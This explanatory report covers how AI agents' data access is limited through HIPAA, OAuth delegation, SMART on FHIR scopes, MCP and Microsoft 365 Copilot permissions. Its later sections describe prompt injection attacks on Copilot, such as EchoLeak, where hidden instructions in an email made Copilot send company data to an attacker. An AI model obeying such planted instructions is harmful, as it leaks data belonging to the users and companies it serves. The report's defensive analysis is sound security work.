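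The hospital agreed to pay $240,000 and accept two years of monitoring. Melanie Fontes Rainer, then director of the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, said that organisations must ensure staff "can only access the patient information needed to do their jobs."

Her comment is close to the minimum necessary standard, but the settlement has a different legal basis. The agreement HHS published cites only a potential failure to have reasonable policies under the Security Rule, the Privacy Rule's companion for electronic records. The hospital did not admit liability. The case is therefore weak evidence of how HHS would apply the standard in a dispute.

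The case still shows the risk of letting an agent inherit a user's access. The guards' logins let them open records their jobs gave them no reason to see, much as Jack Teixeira's account did for him. An agent using a guard's login could have opened those records too, even if nobody meant to snoop. If a guard asked it which visitors had caused trouble on Tuesday, it might draw its answer from patients' charts simply because its search reached them.

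The corrective plan also required the hospital to limit access to "persons or software programs" that it has granted access rights. That wording comes from the Security Rule, so HIPAA already allows software to have its own access rights. A hospital can give an agent less access than its user has, and it could set one limit for preparing consultations and a tighter one for writing to insurers.

### SMART on FHIR scopes

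Hospitals can build some of these limits into the credentials that software uses. The health-data standards body HL7 publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health records. FHIR divides a record into typed pieces called *resources*, such as an Observation for a test result or an Encounter for a visit. SMART on FHIR lets apps access those resources through OAuth. An app receives an access token with one or more *scopes*, which list the operations the token permits.

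A scope specifies whose data the app may access, the type of resource, the permitted operations and, optionally, a filter. The operations are create, read, update, delete and search, each abbreviated to its first letter.

- `patient/Observation.rs` lets an app read and search one patient's observations.
- `user/Encounter.rs` lets it read and search the visits that the user who authorized it can see.
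- `system/Encounter.rs` lets a background service do the same across the data it has been set up to reach.

The user scope gives an agent part of its user's access, while the system scope gives the agent access of its own. HL7's *SMART App Launch* explains that the user's privileges also limit what an app can reach.

The first version of SMART could grant a whole type of resource but not part of one. Version 2 added filters, so that an app can ask for "all vital signs" rather than "all observations", in the words of HL7. A scope for laboratory results looks roughly like this, with the category's full identifier shortened:

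`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, advises apps to follow least privilege. In effect, the filters let a server enforce the Privacy Rule's "categories" of information.

The categories are still broad. If the letter about Walter's scan needs two blood tests, the laboratory scope releases all his laboratory results, which might include an HIV test from years ago. According to the guide, a scope releases every resource that matches its filter, even one that also belongs to other categories. Free text is even harder to filter, because a doctor's note may mention Walter's fainting and his divorce in the same paragraph, and a scope that releases the note releases both.

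Scopes also don't specify the purpose of a request or the final recipient of the information. Nadia's agent could use the same token to prepare the consultation and to write to the insurer, and the server would receive the same read requests in both cases. A hospital can partly solve this by issuing a separate, narrower token for each task, but no scope can stop the agent from putting a fact it has properly read into the wrong letter.

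### Is the standard too vague to automate?

"Reasonable efforts" and "minimum necessary" are hard to turn into code. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises HHS, found the standard unclear even for people. In a letter, NCVHS (2016) asked HHS to explain what counts as a "specific justification" for using a whole record, and suggested giving examples. It also asked when a violation becomes a breach that an organisation must report, and how hospitals should oversee their business associates. HHS last reviewed its main guidance page on the standard in 2013, and the page does not mention AI.

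Most of the judgement happens before any software runs. Under the rule, an organisation decides which roles need which categories of information and what each routine disclosure should contain. A computer can follow those decisions without having to judge what is "reasonable". Someone who knows insurance and cardiology can take the time to write one list of what a scan request should include, and the agent can apply it to thousands of letters.

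That works well for routine letters, but less well for unusual requests. For example, an insurer disputing a claim might ask why Walter stopped taking a drug, and the explanation might be in the notes on his depression. The rule then requires the hospital to have criteria for disclosure and review the request individually. It doesn't require a person to do the review, so a hospital could try to leave it to a model, but the model would need to read the sensitive notes to decide whether the insurer should see them. It seems safer, though somewhat slower, for the agent to propose a draft and a member of staff to compare it with the insurer's question.

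Role-based policies also leave a gap inside the hospital, because they determine who may open a chart but not how much of it a particular task requires. HHS accepted this for human staff after doctors said individual judgements were unworkable. Software makes such judgements easier, because an agent can request access separately for each task and a server can check every request. But a narrow request can still miss an important fact, which was the doctors' other worry. The argument for narrow access is therefore stronger for billing and scheduling than for diagnosis.

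### Recent rule changes

HHS has begun to address AI in health care, though mostly through measures other than the minimum necessary rule. In January 2025 it proposed changes to the Security Rule that would require organisations to keep an inventory of technology, including any AI software that handles electronic patient data, according to *AI in Health Care*. A hospital would at least have to know which agents handle its records. In November 2026 HHS still listed the changes as a proposal. The department also asked the public in December 2025 how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. In reply, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) urged it to put privacy first in all clinical technology.

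HHS issued a final rule revising the Privacy Rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing it. The proposal would have added an exception for care coordination to the minimum necessary standard, according to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. This could matter a lot for agents, because coordinating care often involves insurers as well as doctors. The existing exceptions apply for now, whether or not the final text keeps the proposed one. Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) reports that the new rule takes effect 60 days after publication and that organisations then have another 180 days to comply. Publication is scheduled for 19 November, so the deadline would fall in July 2027.

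The revision will also give providers 15 days instead of 30 to respond to patients' requests for their own records, and patients will be able to have records sent free to a health app of their choice. Disclosures to patients are exempt from the minimum necessary standard, so Walter could load his entire chart into a personal AI agent. HIPAA generally doesn't govern what an app does with a record once a patient has chosen to put it there. If Walter then asked the agent to write to his insurer, no hospital protocol would stop it from mentioning the divorce.

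## OAuth delegation: tokens that name both user and agent

A SMART on FHIR scope can limit what Nadia's agent reads, but the hospital can't tell from the scope whether Nadia or the agent sent a particular request. OAuth's standard way to record both is token exchange, which Jones and colleagues specify. A program trades one credential for another that suits the next step of a job. The new token can name both the user and the agent and carry less access than the old one, but under the standard, whoever runs the system decides whether it does either.

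### How token exchange works

Suppose Dana, the CFO, asks her company's finance agent for the March payroll total. The company runs an *authorization server*, which signs people in and issues tokens that its other systems trust.

1. Dana signs in, and the server issues a token that represents her.
2. The agent sends this token back to the server as the *subject token*, together with its own credential as the *actor token*. It also states which service it wants to reach and which scopes it wants.
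3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy on what this agent may do for Dana.
4. If the policy allows the request, the server issues a new, short-lived token.
5. The agent presents the new token to the payroll service, which checks it and returns the total.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payroll.example.com",
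  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-agent" },
  "scope": "payroll.read",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field names Dana, and the `act` (actor) field names the agent. The `iss` (issuer) field names the authorization server, which signs the token so that the agent can't change it unnoticed. The `aud` field names the *token audience*, which is the service the token is for, not the people who will read the answer. The last field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026. If the server issued the token at noon, the agent has five minutes to use it, compared with one minute in an example in the standard.

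If the agent leaves out the actor token, delegation is impossible and it can get at most an impersonation token, which names only Dana. The standard allows that token to be limited in scope and duration, or even to a single use. An agent with a one-minute `payroll.read` token in Dana's name can do less damage than an agent whose token names them both but lets it open everything she can. But the payroll service would log the agent's requests under Dana's name alone.

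The server can also add a `may_act` field to Dana's original token, naming who may act for her. If the field names only the finance agent, the server can refuse a marketing agent that presents Dana's token. Jones and colleagues warn that the server should know which program is making the request, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for more tokens.

### Why naming the agent does not limit it

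The `act` field identifies the agent but doesn't limit what it can read. If the authorization server gives the finance agent a token with both names and a scope that covers every document, the agent still inherits all of Dana's access, including to the board memo, and the company gains only better logs. South wants agents to prove what they are authorized to do as well as who they are.

To narrow the access, the company needs a policy. Write P(Dana) for everything Dana may do, P(agent) for everything an administrator has allowed the agent to do, and T for what the task requires. A strict policy grants

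P(Dana) ∩ P(agent) ∩ T,

which is whatever appears in all three sets. The first two terms express the rule that user and agent must both have permission, and the third adds least privilege.

The effect of this rule depends on where the company applies it. Suppose Dana and the agent both hold a scope called `documents.read`. The authorization server compares their scopes, finds a match and issues the token. The document service then looks up Dana's permissions, because the `sub` field names her, and opens the board memo, which no administrator let the agent read. The two scopes had the same name but covered different documents. To get the strict result, the document service has to check both names against its own list for each file, so a service built to look up one name would need changing.

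An agent can also get too much access by requesting one token for several services. If it requests `read` and `write` for both payroll and the calendar, the request covers every combination under the standard. An agent that only needs to read payroll figures and add a meeting would also be asking to change salaries. It can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

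Many agents reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The agent connects to an MCP server, which offers it tools and calls services such as GitHub or Salesforce on its behalf. South notes that MCP's initial design had no authentication. MCP's developers later chose OAuth.

Under the November 2025 version of the specification, an MCP server that uses this authorization system must reject any token whose audience is a different service, and must not pass the agent's token on to another service. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the protocol without using tokens.

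Checking a token's audience protects services from each other. Suppose Dana's agent uses an outside vendor's calendar tool and the company's own payroll tool. If the payroll tool accepted any valid token from the company's authorization server, the vendor could take the token it received for the calendar and try to use it on the payroll tool.

The ban on passing tokens along protects the services behind the MCP server. A payroll database that received the agent's original token would log the request as coming from the agent, with no sign that the MCP server had handled it. The MCP server therefore needs a separate token for the database. It can get one by token exchange, which would keep Dana's name in the new token. In October 2025 South reported that MCP had not fully standardised this step and that developers often wrote their own version.

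A developer in a hurry might instead give the MCP server one service account that can read the whole database. This complies with the ban, but the request no longer identifies Dana to the database, and the MCP server could become a confused deputy.

### When one agent hires another

Suppose the finance agent asks a second agent to chart payroll costs. The second agent needs only twelve monthly totals, so the finance agent can give it access to those alone. Reducing authority at each step like this is called *attenuation*. It ensures that no agent has any authority that the agent before it lacks.

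With token exchange, the chart agent can take the token it receives from the finance agent to the authorization server and trade it for one of its own. The new token records the whole chain, with the current agent on the outside:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "chart-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-agent" }
}
```

Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current agent. Earlier agents in this history are listed only for information.

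Authority can grow when one agent delegates to another. Suppose Dana and the chart agent, which works for all the company's executives, may open the board memo, but the finance agent may not. If the finance agent delegates to the chart agent, a service that checks only Dana and the chart agent will find that both have permission, and the finance agent can get the memo through the chart agent. The authorization server can prevent this by writing the finance agent's limits into the new token. The standard allows narrower tokens but doesn't require the server to issue them, and South lists the lack of a clear way to narrow authority along such chains as an unsolved problem.

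*Macaroons*, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, build the narrowing into the token itself. The issuer starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and computes a signature with HMAC, a standard function that mixes a key with a message. Anyone holding the token can then add a restriction c by using the current signature as the key for the next:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
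s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Suppose c₁ is "payroll only" and c₂ is "monthly totals only". The finance agent holds s₁, adds c₂ and gives the chart agent s₂. The chart agent can't feasibly compute s₁ from s₂, so it can add restrictions but can't remove any. The payroll service knows K, so it can recompute the chain and check each restriction.

*Biscuits* work similarly but use public-key signatures, so a service can check a biscuit with the issuer's public key, without holding a secret that would also let it create tokens. Their restrictions are rules written in a small logic language.

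With either kind of token, an agent can narrow its authority without contacting a server, which is faster and works during an outage. Online exchange gives the company one place to refuse a delegation, identify the new agent and log what happened. Neither approach ensures that the finance agent chooses a sensible restriction, and it could hand over its macaroon unchanged. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, CAPMAS, that picks scopes by comparing their meaning with the task, then enforces them with macaroons. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening those scopes, but it doesn't correct scopes that were too broad to begin with.

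### Why revocation is hard

Suppose Dana leaves the company while both agents are still working. Revoking her original token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens that came from it. Jones and colleagues call the exchange a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between old and new tokens, and leave it to each system to pass revocations on. The issuer of a macaroon can revoke the original and every copy agents have made from it, but only at services that check for revoked tokens. Revoking a single narrowed copy is harder, because the issuer may not know it exists.

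Short lifetimes reduce the problem, since a five-minute token soon stops working anyway. But some work takes days, like setting up a new employee in South's example, so the agent needs a way to renew its access. For work that continues while the user is away, the standard allows a *refresh token*, which a program can use to get new access tokens. This is again a long-lived credential that someone has to remember to cancel.

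Shared agents are even harder to handle, because several people may have authorized them. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization remains. If Dana and Omar had each let an agent read the salary table and Dana withdrew her permission, the agent could still read it under Omar's. That seems right for Omar's work, though Dana might assume she had stopped the agent altogether.

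The effect of revoking a token also depends on what the agent has already done. If the agent hasn't opened the salary table, revocation can stop it from doing so. If it has already read the table and saved a summary, the company needs separate controls on the summary. Changing the token can't retract a summary that the agent has already posted.

Agents with valid tokens can also together do something the user never authorized. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent buy one item. The agent delegates to two others and allows each of them to buy one, so together they can buy two. To prevent this, the system needs a shared record in which an agent reserves the single purchase before ordering. Programmers have long used such records, along with identifiers that let a shop detect a repeated order. But after a timeout, an agent may reword the order or try a different tool instead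 of simply repeating it, and the shop then fails to detect the duplicate.

### Choosing scopes for a task

The strict policy requires someone to work out T, the access that the task needs. If users are asked each time, they soon click "allow" without reading. Researchers have tried to automate the choice at several points, and Zhou and Zhang's survey covers three that show the range.

El Helou and colleagues choose scopes when the token is issued, by matching the meaning of each scope to the task. "Find the March payroll total" should match `payroll.read` and not `payroll.write`. After the agent proposes a plan, MiniScope selects permissions that cover it. An intermediary keeps the reusable credentials, so the agent never holds them. If the user revokes the authorization behind a session's tokens, the tokens stop working. Progent checks each tool call, including its arguments, as the agent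 makes it. A Progent policy could allow a payroll search for March and block the same search for another year. The agent has to get approval for anything beyond what the policy allows.

A model that matches scopes to a task may misread the task, and a service will still accept the resulting token because its signature is valid. An attacker who gets text into the task description could also influence which scopes the model chooses. Conseca, another system in the survey, reduces that risk by deriving its policies only from context that a designer has marked as trusted. Progent can be more precise because it checks the actual call, but someone has to write or generate rules detailed enough to distinguish good calls from bad ones.

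A test of such a system usually needs a correct answer to compare against. If the test fixes the agent's plan in advance, it can measure how closely the permissions fit that plan. Zhou and Zhang want tests to also measure whether another plan would have done the job with less access.

### One summary for Alice

Even when a system records a user's permissions correctly, their limits may not reach the service that enforces them. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records the content and recipient in a structured policy, but then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. Because the credential is valid, the mail service would also let the agent send the summary to Bob, or send something else.

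Let P be the set of actions the user approved and E the set of actions that the credentials and checks actually allow. In simplified form, the condition in the survey is

E ⊆ P.

Here P contains one action, sending this summary to Alice, and E contains every message the agent could send from the account. Checking the credential more carefully wouldn't help, because it has no restrictions that limit the agent to that one action.

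The example also separates two meanings of "audience". The token correctly lists the mail service as its audience but doesn't include Alice, the audience for the summary.

The designer can put the restrictions in the token or enforce them before the request reaches the mail service. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests supports the first approach by letting a token carry structured details, not just a scope name. The extension exists because of concerns about coarse scopes, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards agency. The mail service would still have to understand and apply the details in the token.

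Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool should also come with an *effect contract*, a description of what it may read, what it may send and to whom. Software could compare the contract with the user's approval before each call. The contract has to be complete and up to date. For example, a charting tool might start sending its data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same. Each chart would then disclose data in a way the user may never have approved.

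When the system fills in details, it also has to check whether each source is authorized to supply them. It can take Alice's address from a trusted staff directory because the user has already chosen Alice. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob would add a new recipient, which the document has no authority to approve.

### When the plan itself is too intrusive

Least privilege normally limits an agent to the permissions its plan needs, but an intrusive plan may need every permission it gets. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to write a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. If both reports are good enough, the second plan discloses more than the task requires, even though the agent couldn't carry out that plan while disclosing less.

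They propose looking for a suitable plan within the existing grant before asking for more. If needs(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, the agent should look for an adequate plan with

needs(π) ⊆ grant.

Suppose Dana asks in the channel why payroll costs rose in March. The agent could open the salary table and compare each person's pay with the month before. Or it could compare departmental totals in the budget summaries, which might show that most of the rise came from sales. The second approach avoids the salary table and uses only data that everyone in the channel is allowed to read.

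Departmental totals won't always be enough. To find out whether a particular bonus caused the rise, Dana would need the detailed records. Plans can also be hard to rank, since one might read more sensitive data locally while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company.

The agent may also need to explore the data before it knows which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages, starting with a limited look. At Dana's company, the agent might first see which documents exist and what columns they have, much as Intelligence Community Directive 501 separates discovering a document from retrieving it. The agent would ask for the salary table only if the summaries didn't answer the question.

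### Where the standards stand

The token exchange standard defines the `act` field, but McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token or to record the actor's type. A service may therefore receive a token that names an actor but be unable to tell whether that actor is an AI agent or an ordinary program. McGuinness submitted the proposal as an individual draft in April 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Such drafts have no official standing, and this version expired on 1 November.

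Several related specifications are also unfinished. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks as they delegate it. It also mentions work on identifying software that runs across several systems. But according to the post, existing standards are a good enough start for many uses inside a company, including short-lived, tightly scoped tokens with a fixed audience.

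*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project in February to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST asked for comments by 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. One response, described in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, asked for ways to let an agent act for someone without exposing that person's main credentials.

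NIST has since published a summary of the comments on an online hub. The title of the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the original paper used "AI". According to the page, NIST is still soliciting comments, which it will review on a rolling basis, and has yet to develop a draft project description, so detailed guidance looks some way off.

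In the blog post, which draws on the comments, NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. It expects more trouble with consumers than with employees, because a business has little control over the agents its customers bring and may struggle to tell an agent from a person when the customer has shared a password.

### JPMorgan's refusal

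On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in because the risk was too great for clients and for the bank. A spokesperson quoted in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) said the bank blocks outside agents when it detects them trying to get into accounts by obtaining customers' banking credentials. The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers, which are companies that connect banks to other apps.

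This rejects impersonation, but not every way for an agent to read a customer's data. An agent with the customer's password can do whatever the customer can do online, including moving money, and the bank may not know that an agent is involved. Meta's personal agent, Muse, was designed to receive balances and transactions through Plaid, one of those providers. Meta declined to say what would happen if more banks restricted agents.

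Sharing passwords also makes it unclear who is responsible. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reports that some customers have given agents their login details. A person in the industry said that banks typically flag and block the agents' transactions, but can't call them unauthorized if the customer shared the credentials. A customer who shares a password has in effect authorized everything, while a token that named the agent and listed what the customer had allowed would at least give both sides something to check.

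Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage, also blocks unauthorized agents, but it plans to give outside models controlled access through an MCP server. The models could read balances and investment research but not transfer money, according to 财联社's Chinese-language report *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm had not had to block many agents so far, so the plan seems to be mostly a precaution.

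The banks have reasons besides security. Wurster said Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience". JPMorgan has a commercial interest in where agents connect, because it earns money from the approved route. Plaid and other data companies had already agreed to pay it for access to customer data, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025). The security argument against sharing passwords doesn't depend on that interest.

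JPMorgan can block only the agents it detects. An agent that controls a web browser clicks the same buttons as a customer and, as South points out, bypasses the controls that a company builds into its programming interfaces. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. Poppy would help a bank recognise agents whose makers adopt it, but an agent that logs in with a password and doesn't identify itself would be as hard to detect as before.

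## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an agent that uses the asker's access

JPMorgan can refuse outside agents, but many companies buy an agent and connect it to their own files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's office software, had 15 million paid seats in early 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Copilot has the same access as whoever asks it a question. Microsoft has added a kind of audience check in group chats, and the asker makes the final decision.

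### How Copilot limits its search

Microsoft builds one index for each company, covering the text files on its SharePoint sites, where staff store shared documents. When Dana asks a question in Word or Teams, Microsoft's chat program, Microsoft describes roughly these steps:

1. The program sends Dana's question to Copilot.
2. Copilot searches the index and her other work data, such as emails, and gets back only what she may open.
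3. Copilot adds the relevant text to her question and sends both to a language model.
4. Copilot processes the model's answer and returns it to the program.

The index includes the board memo, but Priya's searches never return it. The model therefore can't reveal the memo to her, however she words the question.

The index also lets people search by meaning, so Priya can find a file without knowing its name or exact wording. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also covers words like "elated" and "amazed".

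Copilot can have less access than its user. Microsoft's encryption lets a company give someone the right to view a file without the right to copy its text. In that case, Microsoft says, Copilot can link to the file but won't summarise it. A company can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, which here tells Copilot not to summarise files and emails with certain labels. If P(Dana) is everything Dana may read and X is everything the company withholds from Copilot, Copilot can use

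P(Dana) ∖ X,

that is, Dana's access minus the exclusions.

When Copilot writes a new document from labelled files, it normally copies the label to the new document, much as US officials must carry classification markings forward. But if a company labels a whole team "Confidential", the team's messages don't inherit that label, so a summary of them won't show it. CaMeL and Fides track labels more strictly as an agent processes data.

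### A question in a group chat

Users can add Copilot to a Teams group chat as a member. Suppose Dana is in a chat with Omar and Priya and asks Copilot why payroll costs rose in March. Copilot searches with Dana's access. If it answers from the budget summary, which all three can read, the answer appears in the chat immediately.

If Copilot also uses the salary table, only Dana sees the answer at first, as a preview with buttons to approve or reject it. Everyone sees the answer if she approves it. Microsoft says that if she rejects it, the others get a message that a response could not be shared at this time.

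So Copilot checks whether everyone in the chat may read every source, but only after the model has read the sources. If the check fails, Copilot asks Dana instead of blocking the answer, so Dana can in effect declassify it. Bhatt and colleagues also allowed restricted material if the sender consented and reviewed the draft.

The preview protects junior staff too. If Priya asks the question and Copilot draws on her unfinished notes, which Dana can't open, Priya decides whether Dana sees the answer.

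According to Microsoft's support page, Copilot posts an answer at once if it uses the web *or* if everyone can read the sources. Toussaint, a product manager on the Teams team, wrote "and" instead of "or" in her announcement of the feature. Taken literally, "or" would let Copilot post an answer without asking Dana if it combined a web page with the salary table. But the same page also says there will be a preview whenever some members can't read a source. A company that relies on the preview should test how Copilot handles such an answer.

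The preview also can't account for people who join later. If Dana approves an answer for Omar and Priya, and a contractor then joins the chat and receives its history, the contractor sees the answer too.

### SharePoint agents and Channel Agent

Microsoft offers two other kinds of agent in Teams, and they handle the audience differently.

Staff can build a *SharePoint agent* from chosen sites and files and share it with colleagues. The agent uses the asker's permissions, and sharing it doesn't change anyone's access to the files. According to Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams*, it has a similar preview step, but a posted answer also names the person who requested, reviewed and shared it. If salaries appeared in the chat, Priya and any investigator could see who had shared them. The agent won't answer if the chat or channel includes guests from outside the company.

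*Channel Agent* belongs to a single Teams channel and draws mainly on that channel's messages, files and meetings. Most members can already read this material, but when some can't, the protection is weaker than in a group chat. Microsoft says Channel Agent checks only the asker's permissions and may summarise items that other members can't open, though it warns the asker of this risk. DLP policies can't stop it from summarising labelled files, and it doesn't support information barriers, which companies use to keep certain groups of staff from communicating.

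Staff can also add Channel Agent to other meetings, where it summarises the transcript. According to Microsoft's *How Channel Agent works*, a summary becomes part of the agent's knowledge once someone approves it. If Omar added the agent to a meeting about redundancies and approved the summary, the agent could later use it to answer a channel member who wasn't invited.

| Feature | Main sources | If some members can't read a source | Release status |
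|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in group chats | Whatever the asker can read | Asker previews the answer and decides | Public preview in July 2026 |
| SharePoint agent | Chosen sites and files | Asker previews the answer and decides | General release scheduled for 2025 |
| Channel Agent | The channel's own content | Agent warns the asker | Microsoft's pages conflict |

Copilot in group chats was in public preview in May 2026, according to Topedia's *Adding Copilot as a participant in Teams chats* (2026), and Microsoft's support page still labeled it a public preview in July. Its rules could change before general release. Microsoft scheduled the general release of SharePoint agents in channels for August and September 2025, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Interact with SharePoint content in Teams channels using agents*. Channel Agent's status is less clear, because Microsoft (2025)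 listed it as rolling out for general use in September 2025, but the July 2026 support page still described it as a preview.

Channel Agent doesn't work with guests either. Office365ITPros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* reports a test in which it declined to respond in a channel with outside members. The reviewer called the restriction "just silly" because companies that pay for Copilot often have guests in their channels. The complaint is reasonable, but a mistaken disclosure would do the most damage if it reached a guest.

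### Old permissions become searchable

Every check so far depends on the company having set its permissions correctly. In a TikTok sketch from December 2026, an employee asks Copilot to help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot consults a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security researchers see real cases of this kind.

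In the sketch, Copilot would not have broken its access rule, because someone had given Brenda permission to open the file. Suppose Dana's company opened a SharePoint site to all staff for an office move in 2019, and a manager later saved a restructuring plan there. Priya has been able to open the plan for years but had no reason to look for it. If she asks Copilot what will happen to her team next year, it may find the plan in seconds. This problem is called *oversharing*, and Microsoft describes it as one of the most common risks when a company starts using Copilot.

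Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, told John that companies had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious staff, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired." In other words, the permissions were already too loose, but that effort had made this easy to miss.

Forgotten sharing links may matter less than forgotten site permissions. Microsoft says sharing a file through a link that anyone in the company can use doesn't add it to the company-wide index. The file enters a person's own index only after that person uses the link. A file on a site open to all staff lacks this protection, unless an administrator has removed the site from search.

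There is good evidence that companies worry about oversharing. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears of exposing confidential data. Of those, 73% cited the risk of Copilot surfacing confidential information from inside the organisation. But CoreView sells software for managing Microsoft 365, and the survey didn't count overshared files or people who had read them. Bargury says his company, Zenity, has seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to the wrong employees, but he gives no number, and Zenity also sells a remedy.

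A company could measure its exposure by taking a sample of sensitive files and comparing who can open each one with who should be able to. Microsoft sells reports that help establish who has access by showing how many people can reach a site, counting anyone who belongs to several groups only once. Someone who knows what the files are for would still have to judge who should have access.

Some of Microsoft's other remedies change who can open the files. An administrator can ask site owners to review access, or use Restricted Access Control to limit a site to named users, even if its existing permissions let others in. The rest only make the files harder to find. Restricted Content Discovery removes a site from Copilot's searches and from company-wide search but doesn't change its permissions. Microsoft recommends it as a temporary measure while owners clean up those permissions.

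Hiding a site restores some of the old difficulty of finding its files, but staff who need the site can no longer find its contents through Copilot either. The setting also doesn't cover requests about a document that the user already has open, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*.

### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

In early 2026 the exclusions failed for emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Copilot summarised emails there that were labelled confidential, even when a company had used a DLP policy to stop Copilot from processing them. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. In an advisory dated 3 February, which Office365ITPros quotes, Microsoft blamed a "code issue". Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

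Office365ITPros tested the policy on a system that already had the fix, using a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The policy worked as it should, though the reply still confirmed that the project exists.

According to GMX, Microsoft told the BBC that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The claim about access is plausible, because the users had written the emails themselves. The claim that the policies remained intact is hard to reconcile with the advisory, because a policy had failed to exclude the emails.

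In the notation above, the fault removed some emails from X and left P(Dana) unchanged. This can still do harm, because a company might keep a confidential email from Copilot to stop its contents from ending up in an unlabelled report, even though the author knows what the email contains. Such a fault is also hard to notice, because users see only material they could have opened anyway. A company that relies on exclusions needs to test them regularly with planted files, as Office365ITPros did with Project Bunny.

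### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack that could send a company's data elsewhere without anyone at the company asking for it. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered it, and it became public in June 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about the flaw, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection against a language model product in use, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything.

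The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, it followed the instructions and put company data into a web request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known attacks on customers.

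Copilot read only what the victim could read, so its permission model didn't fail here. The group-chat preview wouldn't have helped either, because the data left in a web request, not a chat message. The damage depended on how much the victim could read and where Copilot could send requests. Oversharing increases how much each employee can read. If every employee can open the restructuring plan, an attacker can try to get it through anyone's Copilot.

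Researchers have kept finding new ways to attack Copilot. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw from June 2026 that could have let an attacker steal data with one click. In December, Cato AI Labs published three more attacks, all zero-click, under the name ReLeak. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft had patched them between September and November and that the researchers knew of no real-world use of them. In at least one case, a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed. These findings fit David C's view that developers can limit prompt injection but may never remove it.

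### Can the asker be trusted to decide?

The preview in group chats leaves the decision to the person most likely to know why the question came up. Dana may know things that no permission list records, such as that Omar told Priya about a bonus last week or that the board's memo has already announced the news. She can also see that an answer contains only a harmless total, while the software can detect only that the salary table was a source.

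The preview makes it easier for Dana to share the figures, though she could also copy them into the chat by hand. Without Copilot, she would have to open the table, find the numbers and type them out, and she might change her mind while doing it. Now she can share them with one click, and three colleagues may be waiting for the answer.

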